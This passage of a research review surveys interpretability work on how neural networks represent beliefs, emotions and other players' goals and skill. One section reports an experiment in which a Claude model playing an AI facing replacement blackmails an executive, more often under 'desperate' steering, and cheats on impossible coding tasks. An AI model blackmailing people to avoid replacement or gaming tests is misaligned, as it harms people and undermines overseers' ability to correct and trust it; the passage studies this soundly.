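Researchers dispute how specific these brain regions are to reasoning about minds. *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT* points out that the TPJ also responds to tasks that involve memory, attention and language. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) used higher-resolution scans to address an apparent overlap with attention and found separate, neighboring regions (*Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*). *Common brain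 areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* combined results from many studies and found that parts of the left TPJ respond both to false beliefs and to what someone can see from their position, but found no such overlap on the right.

The photograph task also isn't a perfect match for the belief task. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* describes a story in which Julia thinks an ice cream van is at the lake when it has gone to the town hall. Julia is wrong about where the van is now, whereas a photograph of the van beside a pond correctly shows where it was. People's brains may respond differently to the two tasks because only Julia is mistaken. The shared heads in Qwen respond to both, so they seem to track whether something is outdated, which is a simpler property than being mistaken.

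Brain scans also differ from patching in that they show which regions are more active, rather than which components change the answer. For a closer comparison, several groups have applied the brain-imaging method to language models. They find the units that respond most strongly to belief stories relative to photograph stories, then switch those units off.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, did this with 11 language models. Switching off the top 1% of units didn't hurt performance on false-belief tests significantly more than switching off random units, or even the units that had responded least. Units found by comparing hard with easy arithmetic mattered more for these tests than the supposed belief units did. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal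 Model* (2026) found units that responded more strongly to belief stories, in a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of brain tissue. But their selectivity was weak, scoring 0.15 compared with 0.54 for arithmetic and 1.39 for language.

Jamaa and colleagues used only ten stories of each kind, which may have been too few. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used 100 new stories for each condition and report that the units they found do affect performance on theory-of-mind tasks. Across 48 models, accuracy on these tasks was also a better predictor than general language scores of how well a model understood implied meanings in conversation. They take this as suggestive evidence that models reuse the same representations of mental states across social tasks. This is compatible with the results from Sahin and colleagues, since a model might have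 some components for social situations in general and still use all-purpose heads to look up an outdated belief.

### Stories built to break the lookup

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests models on much harder stories than one with a single food truck and a single move. Its program, ExploreToM, builds stories from actions such as entering a room, salting an apple, moving it or telling someone about it, and calculates what every character knows after each action. Some characters watch in secret, and others miss things because they are distracted. To find stories that a particular model gets wrong, the program extends those on which the model is least accurate. The results therefore show how badly a model can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails on ordinary stories.

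The table shows accuracy on questions about first-order beliefs. The figures in brackets are for stories that could include secret watchers and distracted characters.

| What happens, besides people entering and leaving | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move between containers | 18% (0%) | 40% (25%) |
| Objects move between containers and rooms | 11% (10%) | 9% (16%) |
| Objects move between containers and people share news | 6% (7%) | 29% (25%) |
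| People chat in private | 75% (66%) | 77% (59%) |

The models did worst when they had to track moving objects, although the rows may not be fully comparable because some questions in the dataset are yes-or-no. Sclar and colleagues attribute much of the problem to basic state tracking. The models have trouble following where things are, even when a question isn't about anyone's beliefs. We would expect this if models use the same lookups for beliefs and facts, since anything that disrupts the lookups would affect both.

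Another of their results suggests that theory of mind requires more than state tracking. Training Llama-3.1-8B on ExploreToM stories raised its score on ToMi, an older false-belief test, by 27 points. But training improved theory of mind only when the stories required reasoning about what characters know, and practice at state tracking alone wasn't enough. Even if models use general-purpose mechanisms to answer questions about beliefs, they may have to learn separately how to apply those mechanisms to people.

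These models date from 2024. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* found that newer models that reason in writing before they answer do better on altered tests. Writing may also change how they solve the tests, because once a model has written "Alice didn't see the truck move", it can look up that conclusion in its own text. The experiments by Prakash and colleagues and by Sahin and colleagues used models that answered immediately, so we don't know whether models use the same attention heads when they reason first.

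### How much of Carla is there?

Everything the lookback experiments found about Carla would fit in one row of a table: second character, second container, second drink. The divergence heads would add a fourth entry for whether her information is out of date. Neither result covers what Carla wants, whether she likes coffee, or what she would think if a customer sent it back.

The model also doesn't seem to keep Carla's belief active as the story goes on. Steele and colleagues studied scenes in which a cup and a bowl each had one color in reality and another in a painting. When the text mentioned the cup again, the activations at that word revealed the cup's colors only slightly better than the bowl's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The models seem to go back to the original words when a question requires it. If beliefs work the same way, Carla's belief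 is a stored record that the model looks up when asked. Prakash and colleagues warn against taking their findings as evidence of sentience, and nothing in the mechanism they describe suggests sentience.

But a simple lookup mechanism doesn't show that the characters are simple. That depends on what the network does with the information after the lookup. A computer uses the same kind of pointer in an address book as in a detailed weather simulation, and people presumably use ordinary memory to recall what a friend believes. The stories in these experiments only require the network to retrieve one word, and the experiments couldn't have detected a richer model of Carla if there were one.

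A model needs more than lookups to write David's lukewarm reference for Linda. Lookups could supply what he wants and what he knows that she doesn't, but not what he would do as a result. The effects of the divergence and retrieval heads add up almost perfectly, which shows that general-purpose parts can combine. So far, however, the heads together have only been shown to produce the name of a place, a color or an item in a list.

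If a model had a richer version of Carla, changing one of her beliefs should change other things about her too. An experiment by Steele and colleagues shows why researchers can't assume this. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. One edit to the activations always changed the color the model reported, but never changed the recipient it named. A different edit always changed the recipient, but changed the reported color only 32% of the time. The two were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where the color edit also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

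Both models are small and the task didn't involve beliefs, but the result shows that an intervention can change a model's answers about a fact without changing its inferences from that fact. The same could be true of experiments that change a character's belief. The steering by Zhu and colleagues, for example, improved Mistral's answers about beliefs much more than its predictions of what the characters would do. A stronger test would make the model treat Carla as believing that the cup contains beer, and check whether it still predicts that she will serve it to a customer who ordered coffee.

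## Whose emotions does a language model represent?

A language model writing the next line for a customer who ordered coffee and got beer has to allow for his probable annoyance. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 fairly easily. It was much harder to work out whose emotion a given representation stands for, or whether it belongs to anyone.

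### Finding 171 emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude write twelve short stories for each word on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence. Each of the 205,200 stories follows a character who feels the emotion. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through actions, thoughts and dialogue.

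They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be apparent. An emotion vector is a direction in activation space associated with one emotion concept. For emotion $e$, they computed it as

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{h}_k$$

where $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation over all the stories about that emotion. Every emotion had the same 100 topics, so the subtraction should cancel the topics and anything else the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations vary during emotionally neutral dialogues. To read an emotion from a new text, they measured how strongly the activations point along its vector.

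Stories written to order contain clichés. In two of the five "nervous" stories printed in the paper, and in a "guilty" story, a character wipes their palms on their jeans. A vector might respond to such gestures more than to the emotion. The best check against this varies only the dose in a user's message, "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", so the other words can't explain any change in the vectors' activity. The researchers measure that activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active, according to *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers.

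The vectors also resemble human judgments of emotions. They differ most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and an emotion's position on it correlates at 0.81 with how pleasant people rate that emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, because even a simple model of the emotion words might produce a similar pattern. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 using new stories and a Gemma model that had not been trained as an assistant. But the correlation was already 0.48 in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before any layer processes the text. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. The pattern seems to be common in language models and comes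 partly from word meanings, so it is weak evidence that a model represents anybody's feelings.

### The user's message and the reply

In another version of the Tylenol test, the user feels great, reports that all the pain is gone and asks for more. When the dose is 8,000 mg instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector is more active in the later layers, even while the model is still reading the user's words. But this user isn't terrified, and Sofroniew and colleagues think the vector here reflects the model's assessment of the situation. If so, an emotion vector can be active when nobody in the text has that emotion.

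To separate the user's emotions from the Assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone. In one, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The researchers read the vectors at the period near the end of the message and at the colon before the reply. The two sets of readings were only weakly correlated (0.11). The readings at the colon predicted those during the reply better than the readings at the period did (0.87 compared with 0.59).

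The researchers chose the messages so that the two tones would differ, so a low correlation is partly a result of the design. It still shows that the model isn't just carrying the user's mood into its reply. For example, the "loving" vector became more active at the colon for all eight messages. The exact figures need some caution because the three correlations are barely possible together. The readings at the period and the colon would have to predict the reply almost perfectly, so the correlations probably cover different selections of emotions.

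The same vectors therefore represent the user's emotion at one point and the Assistant's a few tokens later. Sofroniew and colleagues call them local because they mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words.

### Present speaker and other speaker

A good reply to an angry customer depends on his anger, even though it is no longer his turn to speak. To find out how the model represents the other person's emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI and gave each of them a random emotion. An excited human might talk to a melancholy AI. They then computed four sets of vectors, which turned out to form two pairs:

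| | During the human's turns | During the AI's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| AI's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion point in almost the same direction, and so do the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors are nearly orthogonal to the other-speaker vectors. When the researchers renamed the characters "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got very similar vectors. The model seems to use these directions a little like the words "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is speaking.

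The original vectors, from the stories, are closer to the present-speaker vectors. A monitor that used only the original vectors could therefore miss the user's anger while the Assistant is replying, because the model then represents that anger along a different direction.

It's less clear what the other-speaker vectors represent. The researchers steered Claude with them after the greeting "Hi, Claude." With the present-speaker vector for "afraid", Claude wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. With the other-speaker vector for "afraid", it told the user they were safe, and with the one for "angry", it apologized. An apology would make sense whether the vector represents the user's anger or how people talk to someone who is angry.

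The geometry is also inconclusive. The present-speaker vectors closest to other-speaker "angry" are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", which look like reactions to anger. But these similarities are modest, at 0.33 to 0.36, and with 171 emotions, some sensible matches are likely by chance. The closest matches for other-speaker "happy" are "astonished", "disgusted" and "horrified". All the dialogues also had exactly two speakers, and with a third, "other speaker" would no longer identify one person.

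### Looking for a lasting mood

A language model can also represent the emotions of characters who aren't speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues used 16 short texts that described two people with different emotions, then mentioned both again. When "her" referred back to a calm friend, for instance, the "calm" vector was weak in the early layers and active in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had linked each emotion to the right person and retrieved it when that person came up again.

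This looks much like the lookups that Prakash and colleagues found for beliefs, and it has a similar limitation. The texts name each emotion explicitly, so the model might only be retrieving a word. The test also only involves reading activations, so it doesn't show whether the retrieved emotion affects the model's predictions about what the person will do.

Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad even while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly persistent direction in the model's activations, one that would reveal a speaker's emotion throughout their speech, even when the emotion had nothing to do with what they were saying. They generated dialogues under five conditions, opening each dialogue with a description of how the speaker felt. They then trained one probe on the speaker's turns to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker felt. Chance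 accuracy was 6.7%.

| The speaker's emotion | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed naturally | 71% |
| Hidden behind a different emotion | 76% |
| Not expressed, conversation on a neutral topic | 39% |
| Not expressed, speaker writes a story about characters with another emotion | 76% |
| Not expressed, speaker discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

Despite these good scores, the probe responded only weakly to a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

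Some of those peculiarities may have come from how the dialogues were made. In four of the conditions, a model wrote the opening description and the speaker's words together, so the true emotion may have left traces in the wording. In the neutral-topic condition, the researchers added new descriptions to existing dialogues, which couldn't contain such traces, and accuracy was only 39%. Training a classifier on the speaker's words alone would show how much of the other four scores comes from the wording. The 39% is still far above chance, so some information about the emotion does reach the speaker's later turns. But the descriptions named the emotion, so the probe may have detected a trace of that word.

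In a related search for hidden emotions, researchers computed vectors from dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another. The vector for hidden anger was active when people said they weren't angry in situations where they might be. When the researchers steered the model toward the vector for hidden sadness, it had a man whose grandmother had just died say that he was fine and needed to be alone. They concluded that these vectors represent deflecting an emotion, not a feeling that continues underneath.

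Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may not need to keep a character's emotion active. Since attention heads can retrieve information from any earlier position, information about a man's grief can stay at the words that introduced it until a prediction requires it. An apparently steady mood would then be the same emotion retrieved many times. This fits the test with the calm friend and Steele and colleagues' finding that models seem to go back to the original words for an object's color. But Sofroniew and colleagues didn't identify the heads responsible, and they acknowledge that a lasting state might exist in a nonlinear form that their probe couldn't detect.

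Some evidence suggests that emotional context lasts a little longer. In one test, a user says their marriage has been either "hard" or "good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the late layers, a small difference in the activation of the "happy" vector persisted through the identical description and became pronounced just before the reply.

A whole text can also have a mood that changes with the plot. *The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that rated six emotions after every sentence of a story. Both its ratings and its activations followed the story's ups and downs. But the ratings were for the story as a whole, and a single sadness score can't show that Mufasa's death in *The Lion King* is a tragedy for Simba and a victory for Scar.

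### From a situation to an emotion

Writers often describe what happened and leave readers to infer how a character feels. Appraisal theory, which is influential in psychology, holds that emotions depend on how people evaluate their situation, including whether it is pleasant and who caused it. If something bad is my own fault, I may feel guilty, but if it's somebody else's, I'm more likely to be angry.

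In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tested how models infer emotions. They used 6,800 short accounts of emotional events, whose writers had reported their own emotion and rated the event on 23 appraisals. In ten models, probes for the writer's emotion improved up to the middle layers and then leveled off. They also copied the outputs of attention heads from the model's processing of one account into its processing of another. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, this transferred the first writer's emotion only around layers 9 to 11.

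They then tried to change the emotion indirectly, by changing an appraisal. For each appraisal $a$, they trained a linear probe to predict the writers' ratings, which gave a direction $v_a$. Since appraisals overlap, they removed the part of each direction that a combination of the others could reproduce:

$$z_a = v_a - P_{-a}v_a$$

Here $P_{-a}$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the other appraisal directions. At layer 9 of Llama-3.2-1B, adding the direction for "someone else caused this" made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Adding pleasantness produced more joy and pride, while subtracting it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. The same changes had no effect in late layers and gave psychologically implausible results in early ones.

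The switch between anger and guilt is the more informative result. Both emotions are unpleasant, so a general push toward good or bad feelings can't explain it. But in the accounts that Tak and colleagues used, people who reported anger typically saw someone else as responsible, so the direction for blame may partly represent anger itself. The projection removes other appraisals but not emotions. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions. The paper also gives conflicting results for adding both appraisals at once. The main text reports an increase in pride but not in joy, while a figure caption reports an increase in joy. The theory would predict joy rather than pride, since people are usually proud of things they did themselves.

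Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, question whether the middle layers represent emotions at all. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In three models, features related to syntax appeared first, followed by features for events and situations, then features for emotions. The researchers argue that the earlier probes may have detected concepts that accompany emotions, such as funerals, rather than the emotions themselves, such as sadness. In Gemma-2-2B, only two features had a strong effect specific to disgust, compared with many more for anger and joy.

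*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar order in a model that processes images. Some earlier neurons respond to causes, such as killing, and later ones to the emotion, such as anger. In both studies, models seem to work out the situation before the emotion, as appraisal theory suggests. But neither study shows that a model evaluates the situation from a particular person's point of view. The accounts in the study by Tak and colleagues didn't require this because only the writer's emotion mattered. Suppose Linda finds out that David has been pursuing the job she wanted. She may be angry, and he may feel guilty. To predict both emotions, a model has to apply "someone else caused this" to her and not to him.

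### Acting on an emotion

A model can also express an emotion without attributing it to another person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, found small groups of neurons and attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B that control the emotional tone of its writing. Adjusting these made the model express a chosen emotion in 99.65% of their tests. This shows control over style, but writing in an angry style doesn't necessarily change what a character decides to do.

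Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect a model's decisions. In one scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays Alex, an AI that reads a company's e-mails. Alex learns that it will soon be replaced and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Without steering, Alex blackmailed Kyle in 22% of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. Sometimes it cheated with no sign of desperation in its writing.

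The researchers call this a functional emotion, meaning that the model behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion and that its representation of the emotion concept helps cause the behavior. They don't take this as evidence that anything is felt. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise describes the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

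Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even "functional emotion" is too strong a term. When people are afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster, and these changes last until the situation is resolved. They argue that Claude's emotion vectors only affect its output, as any other part of the context does. The failure to find a lasting state supports their claim about duration. Their claim that attention does not narrow is weaker, since Sofroniew and colleagues report no test of it. A transformer always performs the same sequence of steps, but it recalculates its attention weights for every input. An "afraid" vector could therefore change which earlier words the model attends to, and researchers could check this by steering with the vector and measuring the weights.

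### Kyle's desperation or Alex's?

The "desperate" vector that made Alex more likely to blackmail Kyle came from stories about fictional people. This supports the view of Marks and colleagues that the network treats the Assistant as one more character. Most of these emotion representations also seem to have formed before the model was trained as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compared readings from the emotion vectors before and after this training and found correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones.

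The model uses the same emotion vectors for the Assistant as for other characters, so it can be hard to tell whose emotion an active vector represents. In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" vector becomes very active when the model reads an e-mail in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep his affair secret, and it is active again when Alex realizes that it has seven minutes left to act. We can't tell from the activation alone that the first is Kyle's desperation and the second is Alex's.

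The steering experiment has the same problem. The researchers steered the model throughout the evaluation, so they may also have changed how it represented Kyle, and a desperate man is more likely to give in to a threat. The vector seems to have affected Alex too, because in one steered trial Alex reasoned that threatening Kyle was its only chance to survive. The programming tasks are better evidence about the Assistant, since they involve no other character who could be desperate.

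Some cases are ambiguous even with the full text. A user asked Claude to write a monologue for a fictional AI that develops goals of its own, and the "guilty" vector was active throughout. The guilt might belong to the fictional AI, to the Assistant writing about it, or to nobody, if the vector is responding to the moral tone of the subject. Similarly, the "afraid" vector is active when Claude warns a user about mixing cocaine and alcohol, although neither has expressed fear.

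The word at which an emotion vector is most active may not help much in identifying whose emotion it represents. In Hollowell's replication, even when a passage contained the word for the emotion, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. Knowing whose turn it is and comparing the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors helps more. This may be enough for a chat between two people, but it may not be for a novel, where one sentence can describe one character's fear, another's relief and the narrator's amusement at both.

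Emotion vectors alone are not a reliable way to check whether a modeled character is in distress. An active "desperate" vector doesn't show which character is desperate. If models retrieve emotions only when needed, the vector could also be active at only a few words of a chapter in which a character is in despair throughout, so an inactive vector doesn't show that nobody is desperate.

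## Do game-playing networks represent other players' goals, skill and strategy?

Games give researchers exact labels for what a network might represent about another player, such as a chess player's rating or a poker opponent's card, whereas nobody can measure a story character's despair. However, a player's goal or skill often follows from something simple in the record of the game, so a good probe score can be weak evidence that the network represents the goal or skill itself.

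### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three small networks to cooperate. Each network controlled one agent in a flat area with three landmarks, and the agents did best when they each covered a different landmark without colliding. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict, from one network's activations, which landmark another agent would end up on.

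The first probe scores were very high but nearly meaningless, because the networks had settled into predictable behavior over 100,000 episodes of training together. In one training run, agent 3 was on landmark 3 in 99% of the cases where the three agents covered all three landmarks. A probe could predict agent 3's goal by always outputting "landmark 3", without using the activations.

The habits also meant that the agents hardly needed to infer each other's goals. Matiisen and colleagues showed this by putting one trained agent with two simple ones that always went to fixed landmarks. Agent 3 completed the task in 78% of episodes when the simple agents left landmark 3 free, but in only 2% when they left landmark 2 free. An agent that worked out where its partners were going would have taken the free landmark.

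To fix this, the researchers trained new networks and shuffled the order of the agents in every episode, so a network could no longer assume that the first partner listed in its input would always go to the same place. These agents did about as well with Sheldons as with each other, and always guessing the same landmark no longer worked. The probe on a network's first hidden layer now predicted the other agents' final landmarks with 50 to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes on the raw input and on the second layer did worse.

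Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the networks make other agents' intentions more explicit than the input does. But their 33% baseline, the accuracy of guessing randomly among three landmarks, is too low because a network's activations also contain information about its own agent's target. If agent 1 is heading for landmark 1 and the agents usually end up at different landmarks, a probe can rule out landmark 1 for agent 2 and be right about half the time. A probe might also do better on a first layer with random weights than on the raw input, but the researchers didn't test this.

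"Intention" may also be too strong. The input gave the other agents' positions but not their velocities, and the networks had no memory of earlier steps, so they had no information about which way anyone was moving. Yet the probe did better than guessing even at the first step, before the other agents had acted. It may have been detecting which landmark an agent was closest to, which is a good predictor of where the agent will go but doesn't show what it is trying to do.

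### A partner in the kitchen

A network with memory can learn about a partner from the partner's actions. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. Some partners were quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and others were the reverse. The network could control which of these jobs its partner did, so it made more soup if it identified the partner's strength.

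Probes on the network's memory couldn't predict the partner's speeds at the start of an episode, but they became more accurate as the episode went on. Probes were much less accurate on a network that had trained with the same range of partners but couldn't assign them jobs. This suggests that networks learn to represent a partner when they can use the information, and that training with many different partners isn't enough.

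Part of the score has a simpler source, though, because any memory of what has happened in the kitchen will contain some trace of how fast the other cook works. A third network trained with only one partner, so it had no reason to learn to tell partners apart. Its memory still revealed a new partner's speeds better than the memory of the network that couldn't assign jobs.

The best evidence that the network tracks a particular partner comes from an experiment in which Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner halfway through an episode. They replaced one who was faster at preparing ingredients with one who was faster at serving. The network moved the new partner mostly to serving, soup production recovered, and the network's memory shifted toward what was typical of episodes with a partner like the new one. The researchers didn't edit the memory to see whether the network would then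 treat a slow partner as a fast one. As a related future experiment, they suggest starting an episode with the memory a network had at the end of an earlier one.

The researchers also trained networks that couldn't see their partners. With partners who varied in how often they acted at random, these networks averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a network trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory. The researchers take this as a sign of partner modeling, but performance alone can't establish that, because a network could do well by learning to fetch onions itself whenever the soup isn't ready, whatever the reason for the delay.

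### A chess player or a style of chess?

Karvonen's chess network learned to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million online games. It never saw the players' ratings, but strong and weak players make different moves, so an estimate of skill should help it predict them. Karvonen trained a probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. Predicting exact ratings worked less well, partly because most players had similar ratings. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the random network.

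Karvonen then steered the network with a skill vector made from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The table shows how often the network beat the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, with draws counting as half a win.

| Steering | Normal start | Start after 20 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 16.7% |
| Toward high skill | 72.3% | 43.2% |
| Toward low skill | 11.9% | 5.9% |

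The network was trained to continue games the way their players would, so after a series of random moves it should predict more bad ones. The skill probe's results are consistent with this, since it classified 99.4% of games with random starts as low-skill. Steering toward high skill then restored much of the network's strength, which means it could play better than it had been.

These results show that the network represents something about skill and that this affects its moves, but not whose skill it is. Chess sites usually match players of similar strength, so a probe trained on White's rating may be picking up the overall level of play in the game. Karvonen also added the skill vector at every character of the game record, including Black's moves. Games between a strong player and a weak one would be a better test. A network that represents the two players separately should give a high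 estimate for one and a low estimate for the other, rather than the intermediate estimate expected if it represents only a style of chess.

A fuller model of a weak player would also include what that player fails to notice. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies how the chess network Maia-2 imitates weak play. Maia-2 receives a position and the players' ratings, and predicts the move a person with that rating would make. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones.

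Jiao and colleagues trained probes on Maia-2's activations for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating of the player being imitated. It should have fallen at low ratings if the network imitated weak players by losing track of threats. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which chooses a move from the activations. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. So when Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will lose a queen, its activations still contain the threat to the queen.

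Maia-2 therefore doesn't seem to represent the board as a weak player would see it. But the probes only tested for what was on the board. Maia-2 might separately represent that the player hasn't noticed a threat, and this could even be what makes it choose the losing move. A probe trained to predict which threats players of a given rating tend to overlook would help settle this.

The newer Maia-3 has an even simpler description of a player. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), it turns a rating $k$ into a mixture of two learned vectors:

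$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

The vector for a player rated 1200 is 76% "weak" and 24% "strong", and the vector for one rated 2100 is 58% "weak" and 42% "strong". All players' vectors lie on one line, and a cautious player and a reckless one with the same rating have the same vector.

### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

A label can also make a network seem to represent an opponent when it represents only the pieces. The Othello network described earlier predicts both players' moves, and it stores each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on this distinction.

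The network uses this information to predict legal moves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the owner of a disc in the network's activations and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. They also found attention heads that attend only to one side's moves and switch sides every turn.

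The training games consisted of randomly chosen legal moves, so the players had no goals, skill or strategy for the network to learn about. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) separates the network's representation of the board into one set of vectors for the 64 squares and another for what is on them. The second set represents "opponent" as one of three possible states of a square, and it needs only two dimensions. One separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

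The emotion vectors for present and other speakers at least carry an emotion along with the role, whereas the Othello labels carry only ownership.

### Estimating what an opponent will do

Language models can play games too, and researchers can compare what their activations contain with what they say. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B. They used three kinds of game:

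- In matrix games, two players repeatedly choose between A and B, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to estimate.
- In an extended version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet on having the highest.
- In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. They each give a one-word clue, then vote on who the chameleon is.

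The researchers trained linear probes on the activations just before the model chose its action. They also asked the model directly, for example which card an opponent probably held. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers for the opponent's strategy and card, the chameleon's identity, and the Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own). The model's answers were better only for the secret word, where the researchers compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words instead of training a probe.

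Sobotka and colleagues use "internal beliefs" to mean estimates that a linear probe can recover from the model, whether or not the model uses them. The probes had an advantage over the model's stated answers because they trained on thousands of games with the true answers, and so could learn how the researchers chose the opponents. In the matrix games, the researchers drew each opponent's probability of playing A uniformly between 0 and 1, so opponents who play A in the first round go on to play it two-thirds of the time on average. A probe can learn this pattern in training, but the researchers did not tell the model how they chose its opponents. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe's training rather than from information that the model represented but did not report.

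The researchers also trained a linear predictor on the raw history of the matrix games, without using Llama's activations. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. This makes sense because the opponent has no mind for the model to represent. It in effect plays A at random with a fixed probability, so counting how often it has played A gives a good estimate of its strategy.

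The raw-history predictor was no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type. In these games, the prompt describes two possible opponents. In one example, type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 plays it 63% of the time, so frequent A's suggest type 2, but in another game they might suggest type 1. Identifying the type therefore requires comparing the history with the descriptions, which a linear formula can't do. The probe did much better, so Llama must have made a comparison of this kind itself. This is good evidence of an inference about the opponent, though the inference only requires checking which of two numbers fits better.

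Probes on the two larger models identified a player's type more than 75% of the time in the simplest games, but accuracy fell below 65% when each type had different habits in red and blue rounds. Accuracy was sometimes close to chance when the model had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs.

Sobotka and colleagues didn't run the raw-history predictor on the other two games, so it's less clear what their probes show there. In one, large bets suggest high cards. The other, The Chameleon, comes closest to a test of theory of mind, because one player doesn't know the secret word that the others know. But a model that knows the word could find that player by picking the clue least related to it.

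Networks trained to win don't always keep track of hidden cards, even when doing so would help. In *SkyNet* (2026), a linear probe on an ordinary planning network predicted the total of an opponent's hidden cards no better than always guessing the average. A version designed to track hidden information reached an $R^2$ of only 0.168.

### Slow to change their minds

An estimate of an opponent should change as evidence comes in, and probability theory gives the right size for each change. If $b_t(1)$ and $b_t(2)$ are the probabilities given to the two types after round $t$, and $\pi_1(a_t)$ and $\pi_2(a_t)$ are the probabilities with which they would have made the move just seen, then Bayes' rule requires

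$$\log\frac{b_t(2)}{b_t(1)} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(2)}{b_{t-1}(1)} = \log\frac{\pi_2(a_t)}{\pi_1(a_t)}$$

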